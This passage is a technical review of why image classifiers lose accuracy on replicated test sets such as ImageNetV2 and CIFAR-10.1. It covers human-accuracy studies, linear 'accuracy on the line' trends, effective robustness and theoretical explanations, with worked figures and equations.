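The study's main weakness is that its five participants were all among the paper's six authors, who include all four creators of ImageNetV2. At least three of the five had therefore helped build the new test set and had already rejected pictures they found wrong or unclear. A, B and C had also reviewed the labels of the test images, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. D and E had not seen the test images before, and their drops in accuracy were just as small.

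The researchers also decided which answers were correct. They reviewed the people's answers after the test because the earlier review had covered only labels that some model had predicted. To limit bias, they hid their own answers and mixed in random predictions from models. This second review changed the labels of 680 of the 2,000 images, so even experts change their minds about which labels are valid as they learn more about the classes.

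With 1,000 images per set, chance alone could shift the difference between one person's scores on the two sets by up to about 2 points. That is too little to hide a drop as large as the models', but the study cannot rule out a smaller drop in human accuracy. It also cannot show how untrained people would do.

### What the models' confidence adds

In *Re-assessing accuracy degradation* (2025), Anzaku and colleagues asked whether the drop is evidence of inadequate models. They analysed 564 pretrained models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and their replicas. A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its top answer. The team matched each model's predictions on the old images with similarly confident predictions on the new ones, then compared accuracy on the matched images only.

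They set two conditions for saying that a model behaves similarly on both sets. The accuracy gap on the matched images has to be much smaller than the overall gap, and accuracy has to depend on confidence in about the same way on matched and unmatched images. Both conditions held in their results for 286 ImageNet models. The models were less accurate on ImageNetV2, but also less confident. The team concluded that models perform better on replicated test sets than earlier work had suggested.

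This conclusion depends on what "cope" means. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the images it is confident about and 50% of the rest. If it is confident about 80% of the old images and 60% of the new ones, its accuracy is 82% on the old set and 74% on the new set. Comparing images at the same confidence level removes the whole gap, but the model still gets 8 more images in every hundred wrong on the new set.

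The method therefore tests whether a model's confidence remains a good guide to its accuracy. This is useful because a system can pass low-confidence images to a person. But the method can't show whether the new images are harder or only different, since a model's confidence might fall in either case. Engstrom and colleagues also compared similar images, but they matched them on people's votes, which do not depend on the model under test.

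### Can people hesitate more and still be right?

The results from trained people seem to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' estimate that lower selection frequencies account for most of the drop on ImageNetV2. If workers are less sure about the new images, one might expect trained people to make more mistakes on them.

However, the crowd workers ticked pictures in a grid and sometimes misunderstood the class, as many did with "nail". Shankar and colleagues trained their labellers to avoid this kind of confusion and let them take as long as they liked. An image can therefore get few votes from crowd workers and still be easy for someone who knows the classes.

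There are also hints that the trained labellers found the new images slightly harder. The median labelling time was a minute or less for 77% of the ImageNet images and 73% of the ImageNetV2 images, and four of the five labellers were slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2. In Engstrom and colleagues' data, the share of workers who did not select an image rose from 14.8% on ImageNet to 19.3% on ImageNetV2, a factor of 1.3. If the trained labellers' mistakes had grown by the same factor, their average accuracy would have fallen by about 1.5 points. It fell by about half a point, but the test was too small to tell these two figures apart reliably.

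Models lost much more accuracy than this. The best model's error rate rose from 4.5% to 10.4%, a factor of 2.3. Both findings can be true, because models can fail on images that make crowd workers hesitate but that a trained person still labels correctly.

If hesitation matters, models should lose less accuracy on images that people find easy. On images with a median labelling time of at most a minute, the best model lost 3.9 points instead of 5.9, and ResNet-50 lost 7.2 instead of 8.4. Both losses shrank as expected, but the changes are small enough to be partly chance. The corrections for selection frequency and for multiple labels probably overlap, because a picture crowded with objects may get fewer votes for its official label and also have other valid labels. Adding the corrections together would therefore count some images twice.

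## 2020 to 2021: the straight line across thousands of models

Recht and colleagues found straight lines using test sets built to resemble the originals. Nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for photographs from very different sources, or for classifiers other than the usual networks. Two larger studies tested this and also used the line in a new way, as a baseline for judging robustness methods. If ordinary gains in accuracy already move models up the line, a method said to make models more robust should lift them above it.

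Existing theory had not predicted anything so regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, contrast the line with the standard guarantee for a model $f$ that meets data from a new distribution:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. If $d$ is 0.15, a model with 80% accuracy on the old distribution could score anywhere from 65% to 95% on the new one. Two models with the same original accuracy could therefore end up 30 points apart. On ImageNetV2, such models usually differ by only a point or two.

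### Accuracies on the probit scale

In raw percentages, the line for CIFAR-10 is $\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$. It gives a new accuracy of zero when the original accuracy is 43%, but a model that guesses at random gets about 10% right on either test set.

The probit scale avoids this. It places an accuracy $a$ at $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point with that share of the standard bell curve's area to its left, so 90% goes to 1.28 and 10% to −1.28. The step from 50% to 51% covers 0.025, and the step from 98% to 99% covers 0.27, about eleven times as much. The larger step makes sense because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors.

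A straight line on probit axes has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = m \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + b$$

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks from 2019 serve as an example. ResNet-110's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, or from 1.514 to 1.045 on the probit scale. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, or from 2.144 to 1.695. The line through these two points has slope $m = 0.650/0.630 = 1.032$ and offset $b = 1.045 - 1.032 \times 1.514 = -0.517$. The table compares this line with the one in raw percentages.

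| Original accuracy (%) | Position on the probit scale | New accuracy from the raw line (%) | New accuracy from the probit line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.33 | 94.6 | 97.0 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| 90 | 1.28 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| 70 | 0.52 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 11.8 | 30.3 |
| 30 | −0.52 | −22.0 | 14.5 |

The two lines almost agree between 90% and 95%, but far outside that range their predictions differ widely, and only the probit line stays between 0% and 100%. The probit line is also wrong at very low accuracies. For an original accuracy of 10%, it predicts about 3%, which is worse than random guessing.

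Both studies measure a line's fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the models' new scores that the line accounts for. A perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1. On CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2, Miller and colleagues got 0.98 with raw percentages and 1.00, after rounding, on the probit scale. The fit was equally good on the logit scale, which places an accuracy $a$ at $\ln(a/(1-a))$. For accuracies between about 5% and 95%, logit values are roughly 1.7 times probit values, so a line on one scale is close to a line on the other.

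### Photographs and video frames for 204 models

Taori and colleagues, who used the logit scale, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, most of them synthetic shifts. They counted 78 *standard* models, which had learned only from ImageNet's usual training set and had no special feature to make them robust. Another 86 had such a feature, for example adversarial training or unusual distortions of the training pictures, and 30 had learned from far more data. (These published counts add up to 194.)

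For natural shifts, the team needed test sets whose labels people had checked and whose classes matched ImageNet's. Besides ImageNetV2, they used ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, poses and lighting and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. They also took single frames from two collections of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which have 30 and 24 broad classes. When a test set had only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed original accuracy on the same classes to make the two scores comparable. They included ImageNet-A too, a model-selected test set on which the models do not follow a single straight line.

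The researchers fitted each line to the standard models only. The $R^2$ was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames and 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames. The linear trend therefore does not require a careful replication of the original test set.

The team suggested that the fit is looser on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and the video test sets are small. Size cannot explain why the fit is worse than on the other video set, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which has only 1,109 images compared with YTBB-Robust's 2,530. The mismatch between categories is the more likely cause.

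### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted images mixes how good a model is in general with how well it copes with the shift. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

Comparing drops does not fully separate them either. On ImageNetV2, stronger models lose fewer points than weak ones without any special treatment. The team therefore compared each model with what the line predicts for its original accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the original test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the function that converts original accuracy into the new accuracy on the standard models' line. *Effective robustness* is the distance above that line:

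$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless, if it lowers both accuracies but lowers the original one by more. The team therefore also defined *relative robustness*, which compares a treated model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before treatment:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

For example, a network that scores 76% on the original images and 64.2% on the new ones lies on the 2019 ImageNet line, $\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$. Suppose that after a change in training it scores 70% on the original images and 60% on the new ones. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for a network at 70%, so $\rho$ is +2.5 points. But the network scored 64.2% on the new images before the change, so $\tau$ is −4.2 points, and the old network is the better choice for classifying the new images.

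Something similar happens with real networks. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scores 76.2% on the original test set and has an effective robustness of +2.1 points on ImageNetV2, the highest the team lists. The ordinary ResNet-152 scores 78.3%, with an effective robustness of +0.3. A line with a slope of 1.11 rises by about 2.4 points between these two original accuracies, which is more than the 1.8-point difference in effective robustness. The 11,000-class network is therefore about half a point less accurate on the new images than the ordinary one. The comparison is rough, since half a point is within sampling error and the two networks may differ in other details of their training.

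The standard models also scatter around the line fitted to them. On ImageNetV2, their effective robustness runs from about −0.9 to +1.0 points, so a value of +0.5 points is weak evidence that a method works.

### Robustness to altered images

Researchers often measure robustness with altered images, because noise and blur are easy to add and new photographs are expensive to collect and label. Altered images are a good substitute if models that stay accurate on them also stay accurate on new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this with 38 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, and with several adversarial attacks.

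A large gain in accuracy on corrupted images can bring only a small gain on new photographs. One of their networks is a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training pictures. It averages 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on the original test set is 0.3 points lower, so it is only about a third of a point more accurate on the new photographs.

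The team then calculated how strongly effective robustness on altered images correlates with effective robustness on natural shifts. They left out the standard models, which lie near the line by construction.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
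| ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The correlations are weak for photographs and moderate for video frames. The team did not determine why, but video frames may have more of the blur and compression that the corruptions imitate.

Robustness to some single corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness than the average over all 38 did. For changes in brightness, measured on one version of the altered images, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.56. But training on brightened and darkened pictures did not help, as a ResNet-50 trained this way has an effective robustness of −0.3 points. Training on pictures with altered colour saturation also made little difference on video. When the researchers changed the saturation of test images, a network trained this way lost only 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary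 network. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

Gu and colleagues (2019) had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They think one reason for the difference is that the earlier analysis did not adjust for accuracy on the original test set. Better classifiers do better on both tests, so the two results rise together even if neither kind of robustness contributes to the other.

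Adversarial training did help with consistency in one sense. The team tested this by taking up to 20 frames around each chosen frame and counting the model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But adversarial training lowers accuracy in general. For adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, the average relative robustness on the same two test sets was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary network usually did better even on the worst frames.

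A clearer exception is ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. A ResNeXt-101, a wider relative of ResNet, had an effective robustness of +11.2 points there after training with DeepAugment and AugMix. An adversarially trained network with extra layers to filter out noise had an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7. Methods developed on altered images can therefore help a great deal when the new pictures differ from photographs in texture and style, though they helped much less when both test sets were ordinary photographs.

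### More data, with mixed results

Of the treatments, only training on larger and more varied data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. The table shows five networks trained this way, from the same study.

| Network | Additional training data | Original accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 76.2 | +2.09 |
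| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 85.1 | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures held by Google | 88.3 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | The full ImageNet, almost 22,000 classes | 84.8 | −1.35 |

The amount of training data does not determine the result. Two networks were trained on the same 300 million images, and only one is above the line. The networks with the highest and lowest values in the table were both trained on a larger part of ImageNet. The gains are also small. In what Taori and colleagues call the best case, extra data reduced EfficientNet-L2's drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

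The team also tested whether removing training data would reduce robustness. They trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. More images of the same kind therefore seem to make a model more accurate without making it more robust. Extra data might help because it is more varied or better labelled, or because the benefit begins only above ImageNet's size, but these experiments could not separate these explanations.

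### From CIFAR-10 to satellites and wildlife cameras

All of these results came from ImageNet models. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how widely the linear trend holds, so they trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks. They also tested many of the networks at different stages of training, which brought the total to about 100,000 evaluations.

The models tested included nearest neighbours, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, which work directly on the pixels and score far below modern networks on CIFAR-10. These older methods learn very differently from convolutional networks, so if the line were peculiar to such networks, the older methods should have fallen off it.

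| Training data | Shifted test set | $R^2$ on the probit scale | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered objects | Same objects on new surfaces | 0.975 | 39 |
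| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

CINIC-10 and STL-10 have the same classes as CIFAR-10, except for one class in STL-10, but their images come from ImageNet. The trend also holds in the task with rendered objects, where the model estimates an object's position and orientation instead of naming what is in the picture.

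The satellite images come from a real application, in which models learn to recognise 62 kinds of land and building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges, from pictures taken between 2002 and 2013. The shifted test set has pictures from 2016 to 2018, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy among five world regions, usually the accuracy for Africa. The shift therefore involves both time and place, but the models still fall close to a line.

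The wildlife photographs come from motion-triggered cameras. Models train on pictures from 243 cameras to distinguish 182 classes, including "no animal", and are tested on pictures from 48 other cameras with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. The score is macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, however rare. Many species have ten or fewer test images, so the scores are noisy, which probably explains part of the looser fit. Models first trained on ImageNet also follow a different line from those trained only on the wildlife pictures.

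Miller and colleagues also found shifts with a weak trend or none, including some kinds of artificial noise and tissue images from a new hospital.

### Changes that move a model along the line

The team also changed one thing at a time within each of three types of model. These were a linear classifier, a method based on random image features, and a ResNet, which cover low, medium and high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

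They first changed the hyperparameters. For the ResNet, they varied the number of layers from 18 to 101, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10, and the weight decay over ten orders of magnitude. For the random-feature method, they used between one and 16,384 features. Many of these settings produced bad classifiers, but they were on the same line as the good ones.

Next, they measured the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. As a network learned, its accuracy rose along the line. Finally, they trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with between 1,000 and 40,000 images in each. Models trained on less data were less accurate but stayed on the line. In all three experiments, the line fitted to the full collection of models described the new results on CIFAR-10.2 with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

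The same experiments on CINIC-10, artificial fog and satellite images gave similar results. The fit was slightly looser, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91, for satellite images when the researchers scored models by their worst region.

So if a poorly tuned large network and a well-tuned small one have the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, they should also have about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Someone choosing a model for pictures of this kind can take the one with the best original score. A different architecture, longer training or more of the same data will raise accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but only by as much as the line predicts.

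Miller and colleagues state this as a conjecture. For shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, they propose that every model trained in the usual way, by minimising its errors on the original training set, satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi\!\left(m \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) + b\right) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\,\right| \le 0.01$$

New accuracy is never more than one percentage point from the line. The standard ImageNet models in the 2020 study fit this almost exactly, ranging from about 0.9 points below the line to 1.0 point above it on ImageNetV2, although measured scores also contain sampling error.

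### What a high R² leaves open

A close fit makes accuracy on the new test set predictable, but the predicted accuracy can still be low. On ImageNetV2 the $R^2$ is about 1.00, yet every standard model is less accurate there than on the original test set. The amount of accuracy lost depends on the line's slope and offset, which do not affect $R^2$.

$R^2$ also depends on how varied the models are. Suppose models typically miss the line by 1.4 percentage points. If their accuracies on the new test set have a standard deviation of 20 points, $R^2$ is $1 - (1.4/20)^2 = 0.995$. Among only the strong models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same misses give $1 - (1.4/3)^2 = 0.78$. Adding nearest neighbours and half-trained networks to a chart therefore raises $R^2$ even if the line predicts the best networks no more accurately than before. For choosing between two strong models, the typical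 miss in percentage points is more useful than $R^2$.

The large number of models can also be misleading. The 1,060 CIFAR-10 models were trained on the same images and evaluated on the same test sets, and many are variants of one another. They are good evidence that a new variant will land near the line, but they cover only one pair of datasets.

A correlation across models also doesn't prove that every change to a model will follow the line. The experiments on tuning, training time and data are strong evidence that those particular changes do, because the researchers made the changes themselves. Other changes can break the pattern. Miller and colleagues show that replacing a good classifier's answers with random guesses on some of the images always does.

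Suppose that ResNet-110 guesses at random on half of the CIFAR-10 images. Its original accuracy falls from 93.5% to $0.5 \times 93.5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 51.8\%$, and its accuracy on the new images falls from 85.2% to 47.6%. The probit line from the example above gives only about 32% for a model with this original accuracy. The altered network therefore has an effective robustness of about +16 points, far more than any serious method has achieved on a replicated test set, but a relative robustness of about −38 points. The team knew of no useful model trained only on the original data that departs substantially from the line on these shifts, but they could not prove that none exists.

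### Newer networks on the same tests

Most of the ImageNet networks in these studies were convolutional and trained on labelled images. Later researchers have repeated parts of the work with other kinds of network. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) covers networks trained mostly on unlabelled images. These lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, the same range that Recht and colleagues had reported for supervised networks. But the models' ranking changed substantially on renditions such as paintings, so the original score predicted accuracy there less well.

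*CNS-Bench* (2025) studies vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Larger networks lost less accuracy on shifted images, but this advantage disappeared after an adjustment for their higher original accuracy. After the adjustment, the correlation between size and accuracy on shifted images was −0.36 in one family of transformers, DeiT3. Size helped these networks only by raising their original accuracy, much as it had moved ResNets along the line in 2021.

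Effective robustness also depends on correct labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) recomputes it on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, with a line through 67 supervised classifiers. With the original labels, 22 zero-shot models, which match images to text and were not trained on ImageNet's labels, averaged 3.7 points below the line. With corrected labels, they averaged 2.1 points above it. A possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a model of this kind helped select the images. Mislabeled images would then have been more likely to enter the set if such models classified them correctly, and each correct answer would have counted as a mistake.

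## 2019 to 2023: explanations of the straight line

The standard bounds, which go back to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2007, limit how much accuracy can change between two distributions, but they do not predict a line within that limit. Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound makes accuracy on the new distribution predictable only if it keeps that accuracy close to the old accuracy. Real models lose a lot of accuracy but stay within about a point of a line.

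Between 2019 and 2023, researchers proposed several simplified models of images or classifiers that produce a straight line. A good explanation should also explain the line's slope and offset, why it fits better on the probit scale, and why methods as different as nearest neighbours and convolutional networks fall on the same line.

### Images on a single scale of difficulty

In their 2018 report, Recht and colleagues treated each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. If a model's accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones, so is its overall accuracy on any mixture. Models' accuracies on two test sets that mix the same images in different proportions then fall on a straight line when plotted against each other in raw percentages.

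In 2019, "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of difficulty, which gives a straight line on probit axes instead. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each model has a skill $s$. The model labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A model whose skill equals the image's difficulty is right half the time, and one whose skill is one unit higher is right 84% of the time. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

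To find a model's accuracy on the whole set, note that $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ is at most $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

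Now take an original test set with parameters $\mu_1, \sigma_1$ and a new one with $\mu_2, \sigma_2$. The model has the same skill on both. Solving the original set's equation for $s$ and substituting the result into the new set's equation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

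If the new images are harder on average, the offset $v$ is negative. If their difficulty varies more, the slope $u$ is below 1, because more images are easy for every model or hard for every model, so extra skill raises accuracy less.

For example, if difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet, and a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.12 on ImageNetV2, the line passes through AlexNet and PNASNet. ResNet-152's original accuracy of 78.3% is 0.782 on the probit scale, so its skill is $0.782 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.11$. Its predicted probit accuracy on ImageNetV2 is then $(1.11-0.46)/1.50 = 0.43$, or 66.7%.

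| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Skill | Predicted new accuracy (%) | Measured new accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fisher-vector model | 35.1 | −0.54 | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.23 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 1.11 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 1.34 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

The model was fitted to AlexNet and PNASNet, so only the other two rows test it. Its prediction for the Fisher-vector model is about a point too high, whereas the line in raw percentages was off by 5.3 points.

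Many combinations of difficulties would fit this example equally well, because the difficulties were not measured and the model has four parameters, while two test sets give only one slope and one offset. The predictions would be nearly the same if every ImageNet image had a difficulty of exactly 0 and ImageNetV2 images had difficulties with a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The model can therefore fit any offset and any positive slope, but accuracies that did not follow a straight line on probit axes would have been evidence against it.

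The formula's only measure of a model is its skill, so differences between architectures play no role. This amounts to assuming that the same images are hard for every classifier. The assumption fails for people. In Shankar and colleagues' test, people and models made mistakes on different images, so no single scale of difficulty fits both.

Recht and colleagues stressed that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". They chose $\Phi$ because it makes the calculation easy, and noted that other simple curves would also relate the two accuracies linearly.

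### Two classes as clouds of points

Miller and colleagues modelled the data instead of the difficulty. In their setting there are two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a point $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and each class forms a round cloud with a normal distribution. The clouds have their centres at $c$ and $-c$, and their standard deviation is $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

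$$c' = \alpha c + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed positive numbers, and $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. An $\alpha$ below 1 brings the two clouds closer together, and a $\gamma$ above 1 spreads each cloud out. Either change makes the classes overlap more.

The theory covers linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of the coordinates and answer with its sign. Such a classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. On the original data this quantity is normal with mean $\theta^\top c$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

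$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) = \frac{\theta^\top c}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The slope is $\alpha/\gamma$ because moving the centres multiplies every classifier's margin by $\alpha$ and spreading the clouds divides it by $\gamma$. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Miller and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. If $\theta$ does not depend on $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

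$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The team ran a simulation with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, and taking $\sigma = 1$ for illustration, the right side is 0.004 at 95% confidence. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data then scores within about 0.1 percentage points of 81.5% on the new data. With ten dimensions, the bound allows any accuracy from 68% to 91%. In 100,000 dimensions, covering 1,000 classifiers at once raises the right side only to 0.007, because it depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

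The shift direction must be independent of the classifier because an adversary who knew $\theta$ could choose $\Delta$ to point directly against it. The cosine would then be −1 in any number of dimensions, and the classifier in the example would score 65% instead of 81.5%. Other classifiers with the same original accuracy but different weights would lose less, so original accuracy would no longer determine new accuracy. Extra training data that contains information about the shift could also break the independence.

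The theorem explains why the line is straight on the probit scale and why training choices have little effect. Any $\theta$ that does not depend on $\Delta$ falls near the line, whatever the loss function, the penalty on large weights or the amount of training data. In the simulation, nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line, although the proof does not cover them.

The theorem predicts an offset of zero, which fits the data less well. Under this prediction, a classifier with 50% accuracy on the old data should also have 50% on the new data, but the probit line for CIFAR-10 gives about 30%. These results don't directly contradict each other, because 50% is chance accuracy with two classes but far above chance with ten. Still, the probit slopes for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are both close to 1, so most of the loss on the replicated test sets comes from the offset,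 which the theorem does not explain.

The Gaussian model also makes a testable prediction about clouds that vary more in some directions than in others. The line should hold if the shift scales the variance by the same factor in every direction, but break if the shift adds equal noise in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the line fitted much better when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

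### Models that get the same images right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) started from the finding that ImageNet models tend to make the same mistakes, and asked what this implies when the test set changes. They made no assumptions about what the data look like.

Mania and Sra define the *dominance probability* of two models with different accuracies as the share of images that the weaker model classifies correctly and the stronger one gets wrong. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent mistakes, their dominance probability would be $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$. Mania and Sra call a set of models *ordered* if this probability is zero for every pair, which means that the stronger model in each pair correctly classifies every image that the weaker one does.

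Suppose three ordered models are numbered from weakest to strongest. Let $p_{23}$ be the share of original test images that only models 2 and 3 get right, and $p_3$ the share that only model 3 gets right. Original accuracy then rises by $p_{23}$ from model 1 to model 2, and by $p_3$ from model 2 to model 3. Let $q_{23}$ and $q_3$ be the corresponding shares on the new test set, ignoring for now any images there that a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong. The slope is then $q_{23}/p_{23}$ between models 1 and 2, and $q_3/p_3$ between models 2 and 3. If the shift changes both shares by the same factor, the slopes are equal and the three points lie on a line.

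The factors need only be similar. Mania and Sra require each share $p$ to become a share $q$ with

$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

The vertical distance of model 2 from the line through the other two is then at most

$$(\delta_1+\delta_2)\,\frac{p_{23}\,p_3}{p_{23}+p_3} \;+\; \text{small terms in } \nu_1 \text{ and } \nu_2$$

The requirement does not cover images that all three models get right or all three get wrong. Changing the number of these images raises or lowers all three accuracies on the new test set equally, so the models can lose a lot of accuracy while their accuracies still form a straight line.

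Mania and Sra use examples to show that a line requires both conditions. If the shift is unrestricted, ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can score 50%, 90% and 90% on a new test set, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. If the models instead make unrelated mistakes, a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 can turn the same accuracies into 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line.

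### How well the conditions hold on real test sets

Mania and Sra then checked both conditions on the models of Recht and colleagues. For 66 ImageNet models, all dominance probabilities were below 9%, and 76% were below 5%. Each group of three models defines six shares, for a total of 274,560. All of these shares met the requirement when it allowed a share to shrink by up to 31% ($\delta_1$) or grow by up to 38% ($\delta_2$), plus a further 0.5 percentage points downwards ($\nu_1$) or 0.8 upwards ($\nu_2$).

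These values make the guarantee loose. If three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one can be up to 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Moving the line towards the middle model halves the maximum deviation to about 2.7 points. Real models are not perfectly ordered, and dominance probabilities of up to 5% raise this maximum to 4.2 points. For ordered models spanning the full range from 21% to 83%, the corresponding formula allows deviations of almost 11 points. The actual models were at most 4.4 points from a straight line in raw percentages and at most 1.0 point from one on the probit scale. The conditions therefore explain why the models roughly follow a line, but not why they follow it so closely.

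On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is much weaker. The 30 CIFAR-10 models were also close to ordered, with dominance probabilities below 8%. But some of their shares grew by a large factor on CIFAR-10.1, and covering them all requires $\delta_2 = 1.7$ and $\nu_2 = 0.02$. With these values, if three ordered models had accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95%, the middle one could be 9 points from the line through the other two. Mania and Sra note that only shares below 3% of the original images need such a large factor, and that their argument can still hold despite some violations.

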